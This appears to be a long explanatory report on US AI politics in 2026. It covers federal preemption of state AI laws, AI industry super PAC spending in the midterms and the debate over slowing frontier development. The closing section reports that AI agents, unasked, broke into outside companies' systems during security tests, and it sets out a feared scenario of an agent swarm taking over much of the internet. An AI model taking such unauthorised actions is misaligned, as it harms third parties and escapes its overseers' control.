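The best argument for a national rule is as much about democracy as cost. A company trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere, so a strict California law in effect determines what people in Texas can use, and Texans cannot vote California's legislators out. The most serious dangers also cross state borders, and Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks.

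The industry usually emphasizes cost. At a debate on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He warned that such conflicts hurt small businesses most and might drive services out of some states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a gain that CCIA's own economist assumed.

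Schruers's example is a good one, but the preemption Congress was considering would not have solved the problem. The June draft preserved state laws on how people use AI, and the FRONTIER Act preserves laws that protect minors. A ten-person company that sells hiring software would still have to follow each state's rules for it. The draft would have spared the company a few duties, such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Most of the relief would have gone to the largest developers, which can afford lawyers in every state and often write one safety plan that satisfies California, New York and Illinois.

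The main argument for keeping state laws is that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the end of 2026, so cancelling the states' rules would have removed most of the rules that existed. Legislators can also learn from 50 experiments if they are willing to copy the good ones. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". Fiefia objected even to a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". OpenAI's best model three years earlier was a version of GPT-4.

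Congress could meet both concerns by passing a strong national law and letting states go further only where they have a good reason. Butler suggested something close to this at the debate, with Congress matching the strongest state protections. Companies would then have little reason to complain about the patchwork of state laws, since most states would have nothing to add. The investors' supporters would have to accept much more federal regulation than they asked for in 2024, and the states would have to trust Congress to keep its law up to date.

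### After the election

As of 2 December 2026, no federal statute overrode the states' AI laws. The moratorium and the defence bill amendment had failed, the March framework was only a proposal, and the Federal Trade Commission had not finished its statement. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she wanted new audit and disclosure duties for companies whose AI systems help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

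Her most important change was "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. This would give the industry little of what it had sought since 2025. It would also be hard to pass over Trump's objections. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats would have about 259 and 56. They would probably need at least four Republicans even to reach a final vote in the Senate.

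Courts would then have to decide which laws are stronger. If the federal law required a published audit every year and a state required a confidential one every six months, a judge could reasonably call either more protective.

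## Super PACs and paid influencers in the 2026 midterms

Two groups of AI executives and investors tried to influence who was elected to the Congress that would decide whether to preempt state AI laws. One group wanted light federal rules to replace those laws, and the other wanted stricter rules. Both worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

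### The crypto model

The first group copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost California's Senate primary, and $40 million helping a Republican unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who led the Senate Banking Committee. They also supported many candidates from both parties and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000.

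A super PAC attacks one critic conspicuously so that others will keep quiet. If it spends $10 million to defeat one candidate and 20 legislators then drop a bill they would have supported, it has spent $500,000 per legislator without changing any voter's mind about its industry. Doug Calidas, of the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model" for AI.

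The smaller sums for likely winners buy goodwill and improve the super PAC's record, which makes its threats more convincing. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calls this the "back the winners" strategy. In 2024, one crypto advocacy group endorsed 39 candidates, and forecasters gave 27 of them at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, launched in August 2025. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who also handles communications for Fairshake. The main committee passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In the second quarter of 2026 it gave each $10 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*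 (2026). The nonprofit Build American AI runs policy ads and does not have to name its donors.

Most of the known money came from two sources. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025 and had doubled that by the election. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. HR NEWS (2026) also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity. AI was only part of Andreessen Horowitz's political spending. By May, the firm had given at least $115.5 million in total, including $47.5 million to Fairshake and $12 million to Trump's super PAC, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*.

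The network said it had raised $125 million in 2025 and had $70 million at the start of 2026, but the first figure must have included pledges. Its main committee reported receipts of only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). If the network had received all $125 million, it would have spent $55 million before the first primary, and it had spent far less. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes a later figure of $140 million as "committed", which is more accurate than "raised".

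The money is also hard to follow after it leaves the network. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an Intercept investigation, says Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The FEC requires super PACs to report whom they pay, but if the payee is an unfamiliar new company, the public may not learn who did the work.

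### Public First and Anthropic's money

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. It has a similar structure, with a nonprofit (Public First Action), a super PAC for each party (Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans) and a bipartisan one. The group wants frontier AI companies to disclose more about their models, supports chip export controls, and opposes preemption of state laws.

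Anthropic pledged $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in February 2026. Scripps News (2026) later reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, which would put the company's total at about $40 million. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own.

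Despite the restriction, if Anthropic pays for $20 million of public education that the group would have done anyway, the group can spend $20 million from other donors on campaigns. Those other donors are mostly unknown. In May, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* found that nobody had disclosed the original source of the super PACs' money. A super PAC must name its donors, but it can list the nonprofit as the donor, and the nonprofit does not have to name its own donors. Voters could therefore learn more about who was paying for Leading the Future's candidates than about who was paying for Public First's, even though Public First campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

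As with SB 53, Anthropic could gain from rules it already largely followed. Andreessen and Brockman had similarly obvious reasons to want fewer rules.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that launched in June 2026, describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation. Meta concentrated on state politics, announcing $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project. Innovation Council Action, a newer group that opposes regulation, pledged about $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026).

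### What the ads talked about

In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a lawyer running in a Republican primary, as a "MAGA warrior". Its ad did not mention AI, and the closest reference was to his support for investing in technology to defeat China, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). By August, a library of AI groups' ads contained more than 175 ads, and researchers found that most did not discuss AI, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported.

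A voter who saw only the Gober ad could not have known that AI investors had paid for it because they wanted Congress to limit state AI laws. Leading the Future never hid its general aim, and political groups of every kind advertise on whatever issues sway voters. But a new member elected with the help of such ads learns little from the win about what constituents think of AI.

Payments to online influencers are harder to trace than television ads. Federal election rules do not require an influencer to tell followers that a political group paid for a post. A super PAC must report the expense, but it may name only the marketing agency it hired, which then pays the influencers. Nonprofits such as Build American AI and Public First Action can also pay for posts about AI policy that do not ask anyone to vote, and they do not have to report each payment to the FEC. The federal filings are therefore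 not enough to determine how much either network paid influencers or what scripts it gave them.

### The Bores race

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. As a member of the New York State Assembly, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Common Dreams reported that Lonsdale called him a "random legislator" who wanted to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China".

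Think Big rarely made that argument to voters. It knew that Manhattan Democrats disliked Trump's immigration crackdown, and its ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that serves the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work with ICE. He also pointed out that Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who supports the crackdown, was helping to pay for the ads.

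Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him. Published figures for spending on his behalf vary more. Totals compiled from FEC records put spending by Public First's network at about $13.2 million, while *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Bloomberg and Stan, 2026) puts it at about $15 million. Fortune (2026) reported $19 million, but that figure covers all the super PACs supporting AI safety. One of those outside Public First's network was Dream NYC, whose only donor in 2025 was an Anthropic researcher.

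On 23 June Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who had about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, with 85 percent counted. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but Lasher also had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million to help him.

No one can know how the attack affected the race. It may have lost Bores four points, or it may have helped him, as he claimed, by drawing attention to a little-known assemblyman and letting him run against unpopular billionaires. Public First responded by spending much more than Think Big had, so the two sides' advertising may have had no net effect.

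The donors also did not get a friendlier congressman, since Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. On election night, he told both companies' backers that he wouldn't be taking his "cues from either of you".

White had predicted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the race would matter mainly as a warning, because one junior member would have little effect on AI law but the winning side would use its victory to influence other candidates. Politicians watching the race could have learned that writing an AI safety law attracts $8 million in attacks but also $15 million in support. Fairshake's targets never had such support, so Leading the Future's threat was weaker than the Fairshake threat it copied.

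### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February, it told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. The money had not arrived by the end of June.

OpenAI employees had complained that the company's leaders were trying to block regulation, though Brockman said he was donating in a personal capacity. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a draft blog post about the issue on 1 June. In the published version, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after publication, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m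 donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the message, which The New York Times obtained and reported on 30 September.

Bloomberg attributes the withdrawal to employees' anger after the Bores race. If OpenAI published its post soon after Kwon's preview, Brockman wrote his message before the 23 June primary, so the result could not have prompted the withdrawal. The campaign against Bores might have, since it had been running for months. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and Brockman has not publicly given another explanation. In July, some OpenAI staff promised Guardrails Alliance over $200,000 in total, Stan reports.

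*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the Brockmans spent $50 million, mostly on Republican campaigns. That total probably includes their separate donation to Trump's super PAC, so it does not establish that the second donation arrived.

Other supporters also drew back. Conway, the only Democrat among Leading the Future's named donors, said in mid-October that he would not give again. That month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

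### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for the AI groups' spending differ by more than $100 million. They cover different dates, and they count different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $43.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs on congressional races by mid-2026, from OpenSecrets |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries, from FEC records |
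| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats, from White's tracker |
| $54 million and $63 million | Everything Leading the Future and Public First, respectively, spent on the midterms |
| $185 million | Money that AI companies and investors had put into political committees by May |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

WYSU (2026) published the OpenSecrets figure. The highest total is the easiest to misread because it combines crypto and AI money. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) shows that $170.5 million of it came from crypto groups, which leaves about $79 million for AI.

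The $79 million is the best figure for AI spending on federal candidates because it covers the whole campaign and every group. Super PACs have to report ads for or against a federal candidate to the FEC within a day or two when an election is near. The figure is well below the two main networks' own totals, which add up to $117 million. The networks also pay for staff and state races, and their nonprofits run ads about policy, none of which counts as spending on House and Senate candidates.

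The gap is especially large for Public First. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* cites a TechCrunch figure of $27.4 million for Leading the Future's spending on primaries, which leaves about $23 million of the $50.7 million for Public First. By 26 October Public First had spent another $1.1 million on the general election, bringing its total to about $24 million, compared with the $63 million it says it spent on the midterms. Some of the difference is late spending and grants to allied committees, including $3 million for a group supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Much of the rest probably went to the nonprofit's own campaigns, which Anthropic's money was allowed to fund.

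Even at $117 million, the AI groups were not the biggest spenders. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election by himself.

### The retreat after the primaries

The networks spent far less on the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By then, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races, but only about $2.3 million of that (31 percent) on seats that forecasters rated competitive. It still had $34 million in the bank.

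Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that primaries were a better use of money because new candidates need help becoming known and are still deciding what to think about AI. Leading the Future's explanation is partly convincing, because the primary decides who goes to Congress in seats that one party nearly always wins. Advertising is also likely to change more votes when every candidate belongs to the same party. But a group that believed its message was popular would have had less reason to leave $34 million unspent in October, when control of Congress was at stake.

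### What the win rates mean

Bloomberg counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported, with two races undecided. That is 85 percent, or 90 percent if its candidates won both of those races. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races, or 59 percent. These win rates do not show that Leading the Future's money was more effective.

If 36 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats with a 98 percent chance of winning, and the other 12 had an even chance, about 41 would be expected to win without the group's help. If Public First had four candidates in safe seats and 13 in even races, about ten would be expected to win without its help. These numbers are invented, but they show that a group can produce either record through its choice of candidates. A fair test would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the group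 spent money on the race.

The primaries are a better place to look for an effect. In the summer, CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, two had yet to face voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost. The group had spent more than $1 million on another Illinois Democrat, Melissa Bean, who won.

But the network often chose primary candidates who already had an advantage. When it announced $1.5 million for three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, Trump had already endorsed two of them, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Leading the Future counted Illinois among its victories, but an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said that AI and crypto companies had "spent big and lost often" there.

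A winning candidate may also disappoint the donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the biggest beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal guardrails.

### The close races

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that crypto and AI super PACs won the races they were always going to win, and that most of the money they spent on competitive races backed losers. On the morning after the election, she counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called.

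Those figures mainly reflect crypto spending. Fairshake spent more than $64 million of the losing money trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Excluding that race, the two industries spent about $10.7 million on the losing side, much less than they spent on winners, although Fairshake's $13.5 million in the Nebraska Senate race made up nearly half of the winning total. Brown's victory matters to AI because he was the best-known politician the crypto industry had beaten in 2024, and the super PAC model depends on politicians believing that such a defeat ends a career.

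The AI groups' own record is shorter. These are the most closely fought races in which one of the three main pro- or anti-regulation networks spent a substantial sum:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future and an allied super PAC | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future; Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
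| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) from Leading the Future, in the primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future, in the primary | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) from Public First, in the primary | Marques lost |
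| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First, in the primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's candidates lost three of their four races, including the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent the most in the general election. But party explains these results better than spending does. The Republican lost in every race except Nebraska, where the challenger was an independent. Public First's Republican lost in Alabama, as Leading the Future's Republicans did elsewhere, and Leading the Future's Democrat won in Florida.

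Buckhout's race also shows that the industries' preferences had little to do with one another. In 2024 Fairshake, which Andreessen and Horowitz also fund, spent $2.3 million supporting her opponent, Don Davis.

Public First did best at electing people who already knew AI policy. The new House will include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law who unseated Evans. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly survived a primary in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First super PAC. Outside money is most likely to decide the result in a close primary, so if Public First saved any seat, it was probably hers.

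### Other causes

Republicans would probably have lost many seats even if no AI company had spent anything. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. In Bacon's interview *Democratic “Moderation” Isn’t What Produced the Wave*, the political scientist Jake Grumbach said that a party's candidates now rise and fall together across the country and that the swing reached even parts of the Deep South.

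Some Democrats won with very little money. The Connector's *The Democrats Who Weren't Supposed to Win* (2026) describes Lakesha Womack, who beat an incumbent in a North Carolina district that Trump had won by 14 points. She had spent only $55,000 by mid-October, while the incumbent had spent nearly $2 million. Leticia Gutierrez won by 15 points in a Texas district that Trump had won by 20. Voters there had begun to turn towards her in July, after ICE agents killed a local construction worker.

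The best argument that AI itself lost Republicans votes is the opposition to data centers, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI models. Residents blamed them for higher electricity bills, and Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. In South Carolina, the Democratic winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Carson concluded from Graham's defeat that "being pro-data center can't help you".

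Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, so Graham's loss needs explaining. But the swing against Graham was not much larger than the 16-point swing in Womack's district, where the candidate talked mostly about affordability. Womack was an unusual case too, so the comparison does not prove that data centers made no difference in South Carolina. Common Dreams' *Post-Midterms Report Stresses Economic Populism Propelled Democrats to Victory* (2026) describes surveys in which 41 percent of swing voters named the economy, jobs and the cost of living as their most important issue. A voter worried about a data center's effect on her electricity bill might have given the same answer.

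### Plans for 2028

Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028. The size of its defeats may matter less to the group than to its critics, because stopping a bill in Congress is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few dozen members grateful to the network could weaken a bill or demand preemption in return for their votes.

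On the other side, Guardrails Alliance also plans to continue and says it will oppose candidates the AI industry supports. Carson expects voters in 2028 to judge politicians of both parties by their willingness to criticize technology companies. Conway has started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress when the next campaign begins.

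## The argument over slowing down, July to December 2026

In July 2026, during a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The damage was small.

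Until then, accelerationists had mostly argued with academics, campaigners and state legislators. Now they had to answer people inside the leading companies.

By 30 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to prepare for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the petition's aim as an international framework that could slow AI development, and reports a growing belief that no company could slow down alone without falling behind. Many signatories probably owned shares in their employers. A slowdown could have made those shares less valuable, unless it also protected the employers from competition.

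### Amodei's essay and the first replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that since about the summer AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become much faster. The second was that he thought the attack on Hugging Face could have happened at any frontier company. He feared, without offering a calculation, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

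Anthropic immediately committed to the first of its co-founder's three steps, letting outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. The second, coordination among companies in democratic countries, would need government help because parts of it might be illegal. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and stop its companies from copying American models. He thought one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

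The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the replies. Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that the pace should slow. The next day Altman added that companies could begin without an antitrust exemption or a new law. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he later said that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'" and that progress would remain rapid.

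These men had endorsed rather different things. Altman had made one specific promise, which was to match Amodei's first step. Musk had promised nothing.

### Sacks tells them to go ahead

David Sacks answered on X on 13 September, telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead". He wrote that they were the frontier, so if their unreleased models were dangerous, they could hold them back. The easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, he argued, was for them "to agree not to build it". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes much of his post.

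Seven weeks before the midterms, Trump's former AI czar argued that Anthropic and OpenAI already had good commercial reasons to be careful. If a model enabled a serious cyberattack, its maker might have to pay enormous damages under product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Customers also avoid models that behave unpredictably. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he rejected a waiver of antitrust law, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. If they refused to slow down without such favours, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture or were staging an "election-season psyop".

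Sacks accepted here that pacing might be sensible and did not defend acceleration. He objected only to what the companies wanted from the government. He also offered the public a fair test of the companies, which was whether they slowed down before the government gave them any of it.

### Why a company might not slow down alone

The usual reply to Sacks is that a careful company loses business to a careless one. Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma, and invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose two equal companies share $100 billion in profit. If one races while the other slows, the racer takes $70 billion and leaves $30 billion. An accident at either company would also hurt both, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. Each expects to lose $30 billion from accidents if both companies race, $20 billion if one does and $10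 billion if neither does. Company A's results, in billions, are then:

| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| A races | $20 | $50 |
| A slows | $10 | $40 |

Whatever B does, A earns $10 billion more by racing. B faces the same choice, so both race and earn $20 billion each. If both had slowed down, each would have earned $40 billion.

Sacks's point about liability would change this result. If a racing company had to pay more than $10 billion extra for the harm it risked, slowing would become the better choice in this example even when its rival raced. A racer with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage should expect to pay $20 billion on average, well above that threshold.

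But if the company is worth only $500 billion, it can pay at most that much before going bankrupt. Its expected cost is then $5 billion, and racing is profitable again. Liability works better for ordinary accidents than for the disasters Amodei described, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue. Victims may also struggle to prove that a particular model made an attack possible. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, so the exposure Sacks called "massive" is uncertain.

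Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the European Union would treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims would not have to prove the maker was careless. She presents this as the choice Sacks recommends. But the EU also regulates the largest models directly through its AI Act, so it has not relied on lawsuits alone.

In his second essay, Amodei argued for both approval and liability. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits, which addressed Sacks's objection that approval would replace liability. Mowshowitz, who is usually more critical of Anthropic, agreed with Amodei that liability was not enough on its own.

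There are also reasons to doubt that the companies are trapped. They repeatedly choose whether to slow down, so each could slow for as long as it saw the other doing the same, and outside evaluators would help them check. A reputation for safety may also win customers and staff, which would reduce the disadvantage of going first. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not even be the best sales pitch.

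### Whether an agreement would be legal

Two companies can lawfully slow down at the same time if each decides independently. Agreeing to do so is much riskier, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Good intentions are not a reliable defence, as the Supreme Court showed in 1978 when it rejected an engineers' society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

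Sacks's word "cartel" also has a precedent in a 1969 case, in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled. Companies that agree to slow down may be protecting the public or saving themselves money, and outsiders can't always tell which.

Congress has options between a broad waiver and none. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, proposed ways to protect joint safety testing and information sharing while keeping the main principles of competition law. He wrote in Lawfare that federal agencies could start by promising to weigh the benefits of honest safety research instead of treating cooperation as automatically illegal. That would help companies compare test results, but an agreement to train models more slowly would still be hard to defend.

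A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not have to agree on anything. But Sacks opposed that kind of regulation.

### A "DMV for AI"

Sacks had attacked federal testing in August, when a "FINRA for AI" was under discussion. FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks said Amodei and Hassabis were behind the idea and that it would really be a new government regulator. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, quotes him predicting that models would wait in line for tests, that this would "slow us down horribly", and that China would win.

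A queue will form if companies submit models faster than the office can test them. If they submit 30 frontier models a year and each takes a team two weeks, the office needs 60 team-weeks. One team would fall further behind every year, but two could easily keep up. The government might not pay for enough teams, though. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, while a single training run can cost far more.

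Sacks also said the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years. Much of that time goes on clinical trials and flight tests, which companies must complete before approval. Testing an AI model may be quicker, though nobody yet knows how to test thoroughly for some of the dangers Amodei describes.

Amodei also has little confidence that governments will act quickly. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June essay about regulation, opens with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree, and compares his slowness with that of political institutions.

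The charge of regulatory capture is most persuasive about open models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan with drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper generic drugs cannot enter the market. If the government blocked models that failed a safety test, the rule, like SB 1047, would be hardest on developers who publish their models. Anthropic, which does not publish its models, would lose some competitors even if the rule were justified.

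### Critics who trusted neither side

Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, wrote on X that slowing down helps established companies when "competition is coming up fast". He added that talk of danger was useful publicity before a share sale. Burry has had interests of his own, since his fund disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir in 2025.

Karpf thought Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and he focused on the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertised some junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he argued that evaluators would either earn similar sums from people invested in the company or eventually apply for a job there. He compared the evaluators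 to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

Sacks also questioned METR's independence, but he trusted customers and lawsuits to discipline the companies. Karpf distrusted a race for market share and investors' money, and wanted the government to enforce the rules. However, he agreed with Sacks that companies should pay for the harm they cause. He also cited Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much tougher.

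METR's first weeks inside Anthropic produced a finding relevant to both critics' arguments. In November its researchers estimated, from internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought help from AI explained much of the increase. The finding embarrassed Anthropic, which was asking everyone to slow down, and this suggests that METR could publish unwelcome results. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and the finding may have pleased investors.

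### Where founders and investors stood

Jensen Huang repeated on Ezra Klein's podcast that safety was a job for engineers. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*, Huang became much stricter when he considered what should happen if engineers could not do that job. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore narrower than it looks, and is mainly about whether engineers can make the models safe at the present speed.

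Mark Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that alignment (making a model do what people intend) could become "the gating factor for scaling". Under this approach, which is roughly what Sacks had recommended, a company slows down when its own safety work falls behind, without asking its rivals to do the same.

Some startup founders objected more strongly. After Amodei's second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, who runs a video company backed by Garry Tan's Y Combinator, complained that Amodei spent pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from his verdict. He also repeated Andreessen Horowitz's argument that only established companies could afford the lawyers such rules would require.

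Several supporters of pacing were investors too. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and has agreed to invest in Anthropic. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors and "deliberate pacing", but also wanted open models to thrive and opposed letting a handful of companies control AI. Google, which owns DeepMind, also owns shares in Anthropic. Both companies could gain if the leading developers slowed down together and kept their positions.

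Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #189* that in October the fund offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect each other. Inspection matters because a company has little reason to keep slowing down if it cannot tell whether its rivals have slowed.

### How the argument reached Washington

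Weinberg notes in *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem* that Amodei usually delivers his most important messages in essays on his own website. There he can explain himself at length without an interviewer interrupting. His rivals, and then Sacks, replied on X within a day. An Indian news agency sent Sacks's post to newspapers that Sunday, and people argued over it in newsletters and podcasts all week.

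But many people had heard the warning before they heard of the essay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and posted about the danger on X, and musicians such as Sheryl Crow took up the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo went on Joe Rogan's podcast and Nate Soares went on Tucker Carlson's, and both researchers, who fear that AI could cause human extinction, reached very large audiences. On ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun said that anger about data centers had merged with fear of agents nobody could control. She gave Senator Bernie Sanders much of the credit for persuading the left that the risk was real and not a marketing trick.

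Accelerationists had built much of their audience on podcasts, and their opponents were now using some of the same shows.

The White House brought the company heads together 17 days after Amodei's essay, but the essay may not have been the reason. House members had already introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and officials would have had to respond to the attack on Hugging Face in any case.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

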